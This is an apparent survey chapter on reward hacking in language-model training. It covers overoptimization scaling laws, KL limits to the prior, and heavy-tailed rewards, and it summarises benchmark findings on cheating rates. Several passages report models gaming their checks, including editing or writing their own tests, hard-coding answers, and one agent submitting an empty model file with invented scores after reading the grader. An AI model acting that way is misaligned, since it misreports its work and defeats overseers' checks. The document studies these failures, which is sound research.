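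In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, true reward under best-of-$n$ has at most one turning point as $n$ grows. Depending on the scorer, it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which overstates the result because true reward can keep rising.

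Experiments have found this rise and fall. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on grade-school maths problems rose and then fell as $n$ increased, and subtracting an estimate of the scorer's uncertainty from each score removed the fall. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that, in models that control robots, larger values of $n$ increasingly favoured candidates with scores that were too high. Choosing among 75 candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, helped only modestly.

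### The 2022 scaling laws

The foundational measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI. Asking people to rate every response would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion weights, the "gold" model, in their place. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-$n$ or RL, and scored the results with the gold model.

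The gold score rose at first, then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each method and proxy, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how much the policy gains at first, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$.

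Under best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at $d=\alpha/\beta$. Since the KL divergence is $d^2$, the peak comes at a quarter of the divergence that erases the gain. Under RL the fraction is smaller, $1/e^2$ or about 14%.

The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then successfully predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The RL formula can't be right very close to the initial policy, because its slope is infinite there.

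Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to responses unlike any the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy may learn to score longer answers higher, and keep doing so long after extra length stops helping. Random errors in the proxy are not enough to explain the fall. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, average true quality keeps rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. If quality and noise have equal variance, true quality rises on average by half as much as the proxy score.

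### Selection and RL compared

RL and best-of-$n$ look alike when Gao and colleagues plot the gold score against the proxy score. RL has a somewhat larger gap between the two scores at first and then reaches a higher gold peak, but the gold score rises and then falls with both methods. This is strong evidence against relying on the label "RL", because RL trains the model on rewards while best-of-$n$ leaves its weights unchanged.

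RL needs far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. Best-of-$n$ chooses among responses that the initial policy already writes, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. In RL, each update builds on the last, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Changes unrelated to the reward also add to the KL divergence, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a lot. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods. An RL run that moves a model 20 nats has not necessarily optimized harder than best-of-1,000 sampling, which moves it 6 nats.

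Supervised-style training can over-optimize too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO, the supervised alternative to RLHF, and two related methods. They trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. With the loosest limits on that movement, quality peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The 2022 RL formula fitted the results well, although a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. One method produced little or no decline in the largest model.

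### Newer models and judges

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) repeated the exercise with language models as judges of short stories. A larger judge trained on Reddit votes served as the gold model. In one run, a policy with 4 billion weights was trained against a judge of the same size that reasoned before giving its verdict. The policy's gold rating, calculated from pairwise comparisons as in chess, peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460.

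Larger policies peaked sooner against this kind of judge. The policy with 8 billion weights peaked at around step 130, the one with 4 billion at around step 320, and two smaller ones near the end of training. Gao and colleagues had found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion weights peaked at almost the same divergence. The two findings are compatible because the newer one is measured in training steps rather than divergence. But only the newer one suggests that a training length that is safe for a small model may be too long for a larger one.

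The judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test, but policies trained against them fell an average of 130 rating points from their peak, compared with 60 for policies trained against judges that answered immediately. The gold judge also answered immediately, which may have favoured the judges that did the same. Even so, a judge's accuracy on ordinary text is a poor guide to how much optimization it can withstand.

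*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured what share of new gains in reward were false as training continued. The reward came from a language model that checked responses against a list of criteria. Among the criteria a policy newly earned credit for, the share credited wrongly rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts, so later gains in reward were less likely to be real than earlier ones.

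### How much optimization can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on more comparisons could withstand more optimization, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $K$ is the KL budget in nats and $M$ is the number of comparisons, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

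$$\sqrt{\min\{K,\ \ln M\}}.$$

In their model, each possible response has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a random fraction $p$ of all responses are relevant to a given prompt. The proof limits the gain in two ways:

1. **By the KL budget.** A policy that knows nothing about the rewards gains nothing on average. A standard inequality says that moving $K$ nats away from it gains at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$, for any positive $t$. The tightest limit comes from $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.
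2. **By the data.** $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected best of about $2pM$ random draws, which is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$.

The smaller limit applies, and the researchers show that a policy can get within a constant factor of it. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair, which is enough to rank them. The policy then picks the highest-ranked response from a random relevant group of about $e^K$ responses.

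They advise letting the KL budget grow as $\ln(pM)$. With a smaller budget, developers give up improvements the data could support, and with a larger one they risk over-optimizing. If $p$ is one in 1,000 and there are 300,000 comparisons, the budget is 5.7 nats, about the KL of best-of-800 sampling. Ten times as much data would raise it by only 2.3 nats. Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, so the advice is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting the first one.

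Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded each proxy's best gold score at any $n$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\ln M$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for $M$ itself. But $\ln M$ without the square root explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the square root when they added noise to the labels. The experiment clearly shows diminishing returns to data. The evidence for the exact formula is weaker, although the square root fit better for the larger proxies.

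The theory doesn't explain why true reward falls, because in the model, true reward eventually levels off but never drops when a policy optimizes the best possible estimate of the rewards. The researchers also recorded only the best score for each proxy, so the results leave out any decline after the peak. They used no human ratings and trained no policies. Besides best-of-$n$, they tested only a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates the optimum of KL-penalized RL.

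### How RL compounds selection

Best-of-16 raises the one-in-1,000 exploit to 1.6% of responses, and the rate stays there if the model isn't trained on the results. If the model instead learns to copy the winning responses perfectly after each round, as the coding agent did with its passing runs, the exploit reaches 22.6% after the second round and 98.3% after the third. Three rounds have the same effect as a single round of best-of-4,096, because $16^3=4{,}096$. We therefore can't tell much about the strength of optimization from the group size without also knowing how many times training builds on its own results.

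*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested a similar calculation in real RL by training a small Qwen model on maths problems, with language models judging the answers. Some judges accept a lone opening brace, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. The model almost never wrote such answers, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on data containing 14 such patterns at different rates.

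A pattern's exposure is the number of rewarded responses it is expected to earn per step before RL has changed the model. It equals the number of responses per step, times the rate at which the model produces the pattern, times the rate at which the judge accepts it. In all 12 of the main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first, while the pattern with the highest acceptance rate took hold first in only six.

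Exploitation began after a pattern had been rewarded 234 to 804 times, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time it took. Suppose an exploit appears in one of every 1,000 responses and the judge always accepts it. With 256 responses per step, it would be rewarded about 77 times in a 300-step run if its rate stayed constant, which is probably too few for exploitation to begin. With the 4,096 responses per update that NVIDIA used for Nemotron, it would reach 234 rewards within 58 updates. Nobody has tested whether the same count applies at that scale, but if it does, a loophole that looks harmless in a small trial could take over in a large run.

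Exploitation also depended on problem difficulty, occurring on hard prompts in seven matched pairs of runs in the core experiments and never on easy ones. When honest attempts mostly fail, an exploit may be the only response in its group to earn a reward, and the algorithm then reinforces it more strongly.

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), by the company Prime Intellect, describes a simpler experiment that supports the same conclusion. A model with a billion weights earned a hidden reward for using a particular word in its stories. A word that initially appeared in 7.81% of stories appeared in half of them after 11 training steps, while one that initially appeared in 0.31% took 45 steps. "Tuesday", which initially appeared in 0.16%, was in 47.7% of stories when training stopped at step 100. In this experiment, the model took longer to exploit rarer words but still learned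 to use them.

In a separate test with a set of writing rules, the hidden word appeared in half of responses after 38 steps when the visible task was practically impossible, and after 77 steps when it was moderately difficult. The researchers conclude that a task the model can still improve at competes with the exploit. These are toy tasks with a planted reward, but they suggest that the same amount of training can amplify an exploit much more when there is little else to learn.

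### Predicting when hacking takes over

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) has the most extensive data on the timing of reward hacking. It reports 325 RL runs on programming problems, using Qwen models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The model could cheat on one set of problems by writing its own test function, which would count as the real one, and on the other by hard-coding the answers to a few visible examples. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the responses are hacks.

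The same starting model reached onset at very different times depending on the training recipe:

- **Responses per problem.** Increasing the number from 16 to as many as 64 could bring onset forward, since a larger sample is more likely to include a rare hack.
- **Learning rate.** The learning rate determines how far each update moves the weights, and changing it also shifted onset substantially.
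- **Order of problems.** Starting with easy problems led to earlier onset than many other orders. The researchers suggest that this leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the hacks.

Deng and colleagues found that models that hacked more often before training did not always reach onset sooner. They compared different models and recipes, whereas Prime Intellect compared words under one fixed recipe, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. The initial hacking rate helps compare loopholes under the same training, but it isn't enough to predict when a particular run will go wrong.

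SimHack, their simulator, is meant to make that prediction without carrying out the run. For each programming problem, it keeps three probabilities: that the model solves it, hacks it or does something else. At each step it samples outcomes from these probabilities, then updates them for all the problems, including those not in the current batch. A hack that earns a reward on one problem can therefore spread to others, as the shared wrong answer did in the tiny multiplication model. SimHack estimates the size of these updates from a few real runs.

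The researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the median onset for eight recipes on the larger one. Its predictions were off by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict another five gave an average error of 23.5%, so runs of the same recipe vary considerably. Both errors were zero for one low-learning-rate recipe, probably because none of its runs reached onset and the researchers recorded the final step instead. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

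Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the same problems. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orderings, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before onset. The reward, the loophole and the RL algorithm were unchanged, so a forecaster who knew only that the models were trained with reinforcement learning would have had no reason to expect any difference.

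A later onset gives developers more time to stop training but doesn't remove the loophole. SimHack can estimate when a known exploit will take over, but it needs earlier runs in the same environment and a detector that recognizes the hack, so it can't predict an exploit that never appeared in those runs.

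## Does staying close to the prior keep a model from exploiting loopholes?

Developers who add a KL penalty rely partly on the argument that a pretrained model rarely exploits loopholes, so a model that stays close to it should rarely exploit them either. This argument concerns distance (how far the policy has moved), which is different from optimization strength (how hard training selects for reward). If a checker accepts every response, a long RL run has no basis for favoring some responses over others and may hardly move the model. Fine-tuning a model to answer in French can move it far without any reward.

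### What a few nats can buy

A policy that always takes an action of prior probability $p$ is at least $\ln(1/p)$ nats from the prior. For three exploits, the table gives the minimum distance if the policy always uses the exploit and if it uses it half the time. The last column gives the largest share of responses that can contain the exploit if the policy stays within 1 nat of the prior.

| Exploit's frequency in the prior | Always used | Used half the time | Largest share within 1 nat |
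|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 nats | 1.6 nats | 36% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 nats | 2.8 nats | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 nats | 6.2 nats | 9.5% |

The exploit in the last row is ten thousand times rarer than the one in the first, yet making it routine requires moving only three times as far from the prior. That distance alone doesn't determine how soon training makes an exploit routine. In the SimHack experiments, models that hacked more at the start did not always reach onset sooner.

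*Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows that when training starts at the prior and follows the exact gradient, a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ keeps the model's divergence from the prior to at most $(1-p_0)/\beta$, where $p_0$ is the initial pass rate. The hacking rate can then change by at most the square root of half the divergence. If the model starts with a pass rate of 50%, guaranteeing that hacking changes by no more than 10 percentage points means limiting the divergence to 0.02 nats, which takes a $\beta$ of 25. A $\beta$ of 0.05, already higher than many developers use, only limits the divergence to 10 nats. That is enough to make an exploit routine even if the prior produces it only once in 22,000 responses.

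These are worst cases, and the real change may be much smaller. But the penalty limits only the size of the change, so if training has made the model more honest than its prior, the penalty pulls it back toward the prior.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more favourable result. Under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy takes an astronomical number of bits to specify, but a tight enough KL limit can make even a crude proxy useful. The theorem shows only that a suitable proxy exists, so it doesn't help a developer check whether a particular reward and limit are safe.

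### Does RL add abilities or select among them?

The prior would constrain a model more if RL could only reweight what the model already does. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing base models with RLVR-trained versions on maths, programming and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

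RL can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the share of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 6% to 45%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

A model that gets hundreds of attempts could guess the right answer, so the researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25, at least one solution was valid. They also found, on just two competition problems, that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made coverage at 128 attempts much worse, so the penalty did not preserve the base model's range.

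In this comparison, RL mostly kept the model within its old behaviour, but imitation did extend that range. A small Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was allowed.

Later work disputes how strict the limit is. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but the overall score hid this because the model became unable to solve others. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) similarly reports that GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and gained 5.4%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting which problems a model loses, as well as its final score.

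Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a solution is absent from the prior. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time. An ability that looks new may be an old one that was too rare to show up.

Coverage doesn't always shrink, either. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tracked a one-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints. Accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and coverage at 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that RLVR brings out the model's best existing reasoning without changing it. The high initial coverage supports that conclusion, but the rise in coverage is harder to reconcile with it.

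*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) provides the most controlled evidence. The researchers invented an arithmetic with relabelled numbers, so that a small Qwen model couldn't rely on maths it already knew. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The model could solve either kind by working forwards or backwards, but forwards was much easier for the first kind and backwards for the second. The researchers used SFT to teach one strategy or both, then ran RL on longer problems.

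| Strategies taught by SFT | Accuracy on long problems before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

Before RL, the model that knew both strategies chose between them at random. Within about 40 steps, RL taught it to match the strategy to the problem. RL also made the backward-only model better at the strategy it already had, raising its score from 38.9% to 96.0% on problems suited to that strategy. This improvement appeared only when the RL problems were harder than the SFT ones. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategy emerge, and RL did not teach the model to chain problems together unless SFT had included some examples of chaining. They note that another group did get RL to combine separate skills, and that longer training on hard problems may produce new skills.

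Training can often produce loophole exploitation just by selecting behavior the base model already shows. If the training text describes editing tests, the model doesn't have to invent that exploit. Making an exploit routine when the base model produces it once in 256 attempts requires a KL divergence of only about 5.5 nats from the base model. So even if Yue and colleagues are right that RLVR stays within what the base model can already do, many exploits remain within reach. The limit would help most against a strategy that nobody has written down and that the model would almost never try.

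### RL can move a model less than imitation does

Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL without a KL penalty moved their model less far from its starting point than SFT did. The usual split suggests the opposite, that imitation keeps a model near its human-like starting point and RL pulls it away. Divergence from the original model explained 96% of the variation in forgetting on their digit-recognition task, whichever method they used, and 71% in language models. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well.

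To find the cause, the researchers compared four methods on science questions. GRPO and a simpler method that only imitates the model's correct answers trained the model on its own responses. Ordinary SFT and a method that also pushes the model away from wrong answers used responses from elsewhere. The first two moved the model less far from its prior for the same accuracy. The difference came from whose responses the model learned from, so a model that imitates its own successes also stays close to its prior.

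RL may even undo some of the drift that SFT causes. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, trained models on a game in which players combine four cards to make 24, then tested them with different values for the face cards. As SFT continued, a Llama model's accuracy under the changed rules peaked at 17.5% and then fell to 9.0%. RL raised it back to 15.4%, but after too much SFT, RL could no longer restore the lost accuracy. The experiment covers only one game, but it suggests that RL can move a model away from its SFT version while restoring some of the ability it lost during SFT.

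The evidence on forgetting transfers poorly to loopholes, partly because of how Shenfeld and colleagues measured distance. Their best predictor of forgetting is a KL divergence that takes the two policies in the opposite order from the RLHF penalty. By this measure, a model that uses an exploit half the time is about 0.69 nats from its prior, whether the prior used the exploit one time in a thousand or one time in a million.

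A policy close to the prior isn't necessarily honest, either. On the very hard bug, the coding agent's repairs pass one time in a thousand, so always producing a working repair is 6.9 nats from the prior, while always editing the test is 4.6. On the easier bug, always producing a working repair is only 0.5 nats away. A preference for the nearest successful policy therefore favours honesty when honest success is common and cheating when it is rare.

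At the ideal optimum for a pass-or-fail reward, the prior also determines how the model passes. Li and colleagues note in their study of the tiny multiplication model that the ratio of hacks to correct answers among accepted responses to a prompt is the same as in the prior for every value of $\beta$.

Ordinary gradient training departs from this even when every prompt has its own weights. For two accepted responses with probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the log of their ratio changes at a rate proportional to

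$$(\pi_1-\pi_2)(1-V),$$

where $V$ is the pass rate. The more common response pulls further ahead until the model passes every time. On the very hard bug, edits start out ten times as common as working repairs, so training adds to their lead. Shenfeld and colleagues avoid this effect in their proof that RL finds the nearest successful policy, because they treat each round as a complete refit to the model's own successes. They also assume that any mixture of two allowed policies is itself allowed, which isn't generally true of neural networks. Li and colleagues contrast studies in which RL mostly inherits hacking from the prior with others, such as Countdown-Code, in which it amplifies hacking.

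### The prior is only an imitation

Even a perfectly enforced KL limit keeps a model close to its prior, not to the people the prior imitates. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this difference could matter a great deal. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the paper, also wrote the defence of pure imitation.

Their first point is that KL divergence has no triangle inequality. With ordinary distances, if A is near B and B is near C, then A can't be far from C. Suppose trusted programmers never edit tests, but a model trained to imitate them edits tests 1% of the time because it has too little data to rule this out. The pretraining loss measures the divergence from the programmers to the model, which is only 0.01 nats. If the RL policy is identical to the model, its divergence from that prior is zero, but its divergence from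 the programmers is infinite because it sometimes does something they never do.

The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator called Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable explanation of the demonstrators' behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. After any event that has never happened before, the theorem says, some policy gets nearly the highest possible reward while staying close to the imitator. Apart from a constant, the divergence in bits is at most roughly the length of the code for three things: the event, the reward, and a number that combines the target reward with the probability of the history so far. The proof works as follows:

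1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrators, and write a variant that makes the same predictions until the new event happens. After that, the variant follows a near-optimal policy for the reward.
2. If the variant needs $\Delta$ extra bits of code, its initial weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's.
3. Until the event happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can lower the variant's weight relative to the original's.
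4. When the event happens, the imitator therefore still gives the near-optimal policies at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ of its weight. An RL agent can follow such a policy at a total cost of about $\Delta$ bits.

With an invented $\Delta$ of 100 bits, the total divergence is 69 nats, or less than 0.0001 nats per token over a million tokens. A pure imitator would behave this way with a probability of about $2^{-100}$. Cohen and Hutter can trust imitation and distrust RL built on it because an exception that takes 100 bits to describe is too unlikely for an imitator to act on, but may earn an RL agent enough reward to justify the added divergence.

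More data hardly helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that as the demonstrations accumulate, the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The researchers tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. An RL agent played a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral played the student and also served as the agent's prior. After each reply from the student, the agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. Instead of penalizing divergence from the prior, the researchers capped it at 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens.

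With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the scorer rated as neutral, giving a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more of these empty exchanges. It used most of its budget on the first few replies, because once the conversation had gone silent, Mixtral predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only some of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

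When conversations were longer but the limit on total divergence stayed the same, empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter conversations at 10 nats and more frequent at 20 nats. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence, since a switch in behavior at the start can add a lot of divergence while the average per token stays small.

They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. This is a reasonable guess, but they had no way to check it. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral while moving more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral had learned from. The experiment also had only seven training runs, and they discarded one because the agent had learned too little.

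Current training doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and the theorem describes an agent with one long lifetime, whereas standard RLHF rewards single replies. The theorem proves that a policy exists but doesn't show that training would find it. RL will never sample behaviour with a probability of $2^{-100}$, although it might reach such behaviour in stages if each stage earned some reward. The lack of a triangle inequality matters more today, because it applies to any imitator that assigns some probability to actions its demonstrators would never take.

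Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps every explanation of the demonstrators that still has enough weight, gives each action the lowest probability that any of these explanations assigns it, and puts the remaining probability on asking for help. If the true explanation is among those it keeps, a policy within 10 nats of this imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrators. They sum up the principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model.

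### Unlimited reward at almost no distance

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found another weakness that comes from the reward and would remain even if the prior copied people perfectly. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and consider how often the error is extreme. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. They prove that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the prior, then for any target average proxy reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

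Such a policy uses extreme responses very rarely. Suppose a response from the prior scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, which makes the average score 1.5. A policy that raised the frequency of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in 100 would raise the average by about 15 and move 0.15 nats from the prior. A policy that raised the frequency of scores above a million from one in $10^{18}$ to one in 100,000 would also raise the average by about 15, but it would move only 0.0003 nats. With a light tail, such as a probability of $e^{-t}$, policies that reached these scores as often as the first two did would each raise the average by about 10 and move about 10 nats.

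If the true reward has a light tail, its average hardly changes, because nearly all responses are still ones the prior would give. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing useful. The second policy exploits the reward in one of every 100,000 responses, which is much less worrying than routine cheating unless those few responses do enormous damage.

Kwa and colleagues also show that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward and the error are independent, both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit. Independence is the hardest of these conditions to meet. Suppose the true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and errors have a standard deviation of 2 for responses with a true reward between −1 and 1, while other responses have no error. The highest proxy scores then go to mediocre responses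 with large errors, and selecting for ever higher scores brings the average true reward back to 0. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall, even though open reward models seem to have light tails.

They tested two open reward models and found that the scores of randomly sampled text looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have increased the divergence from the prior by 13.35 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02. A stronger search might find sequences with higher scores.

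Most RLVR avoids this failure because a reward of 0 or 1 has no tail. Ordinary loopholes remain, since a model that deletes a test still earns the full reward of 1. Limiting the reward can also distort the task. A trading agent whose rewards are capped at a fixed gain or loss has no reason to treat a ruinous loss as worse than a moderate one.

A different measure of distance could help where rewards must stay unbounded. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence. One version of Rényi divergence takes the logarithm of the average probability ratio, whereas KL averages the logarithm of the ratio. By this measure, the two policies in the example are 11.5 and 18.4 nats from the prior, so the more extreme exploit is penalized more instead of less. The paper's proof covers many heavy-tailed rewards, but not those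 with tails as heavy as $1/t^3$.

### When the prior moves

Developers sometimes replace the prior during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights for an unusually long time. It used a KL penalty but periodically made the current model the new reference policy, which reset the penalty to zero however far the model had already moved from the original prior. Performance rose by 14.7% in maths and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

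*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) derives how resets change the optimum. Each round multiplies a response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so $k$ rounds have the same optimum as a single round with a coefficient of $\beta/k$. In the essay example, the model exploits the reward model 40% of the time after one round at $\beta=1$ and 99% of the time after four. In the paper's experiments, however, training with resets reached a higher true reward than a single run at a similar proxy reward. The optimum can't explain this difference, so the path training took must have mattered.

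A reported KL divergence is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model it is measured from. A run that resets its reference model several times can end a few nats from the latest reference but much further from the pretrained model. If the reference is an SFT model that has already copied a few exploits, as in Countdown-Code, staying close to it preserves them.

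## Do the four variables predict cheating better than the label does?

The strongest evidence for sorting models by the label "imitation" or "reinforcement learning" comes from two models that DeepSeek built on the same pretrained base. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave both models the same tasks in the same sandbox. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training was mainly SFT, used an exploit in 0.6% of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to RL, used one in 13.9%.

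### Two models from one base

The tasks resemble ordinary technical work, such as extracting records from a log or speeding up a slow program. An agent can do all of them honestly, but as in many public benchmarks, it can also read grading scripts and other files stored alongside its own. In one run, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small prediction model. It read the script that checked submissions, worked out that the script never loaded the model file, and submitted an empty one with invented scores. In its reasoning, it described this as a way to produce a valid submission in the time available.

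The gap appeared in all four families of tasks, and the 95% confidence intervals are far apart, at 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero. R1-Zero's rate is 23 times V3's, a difference of 4.5 bits, which is well within the 8.2 bits that RLHF and RLVR contributed in Byrnes's invented proof. Some of the smallest figures are puzzling. V3's rate in one family is 0.4%, for example, but a single exploit in ten instances of six steps each would be 1.7%. The overall gap is too large to be explained by such discrepancies.

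The cause of the gap is less certain. Thaman describes the comparison as observational, because the two models' whole post-training pipelines differ. R1-Zero never had the SFT that V3 had, so some of its cheating could come from missing examples of good conduct. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 describes an RL stage after SFT, so V3 isn't a pure imitator, and the label "RL" strictly applies to both models.

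A version of the label also predicts cheating well in the wider results. Thaman tested 13 models and classed five (o1, o3-mini, o4-mini, o3 and R1-Zero) as post-trained mostly with RL for reasoning. Those five cheated in 9.6% of runs on average, compared with 1.4% for the other eight. That single distinction accounts for 77% of the variance between the models.

But the groups differ in how much RL dominates post-training, and perhaps in the kind of RL, rather than in whether they were trained by imitation or RL. The group of eight includes GPT-4o and the Claude 4.5 models, for which Thaman describes RL as one part of a broader training pipeline. The categories are also somewhat loose. Thaman treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Anthropic's more reasoning-oriented model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the less reasoning-oriented one, although the newer model can also reason at length before answering.

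### Same training, different rates

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits on the standard tasks, so their true rates are probably below 1.3%. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 11.8% of runs. Skill doesn't explain the difference, since Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and o3 completed 87.9%.

Thaman also wrote harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and the same shortcuts. The median number of tool calls in an honest solution rose from 12 to 23. Every model cheated more, including Sonnet 4.5 (1.8%) and Opus 4.5 (1.2%), although increases that small could be chance. V3 went from 0.6% to 3.9% and R1-Zero from 13.9% to 22.3%, so the ratio between them fell from 23 to less than 6. Knowing how a model was trained is therefore less useful for predicting cheating when the task is hard to solve honestly. Experiments on RL found a similar pattern during training, where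 exploits came to dominate on problems that honest attempts seldom solved.

Cheating also increased when agents had to complete more steps in a chain. Rates were low for one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step being the first one that the grader checks against hidden data, so the agent can't check its own work. This explains the jump better than the episode horizon does, and chain length measures the length of the task rather than the horizon used in training. The increase was steeper for the models trained mostly with RL for reasoning. Long training episodes might have caused that, but so might several other differences in their training.

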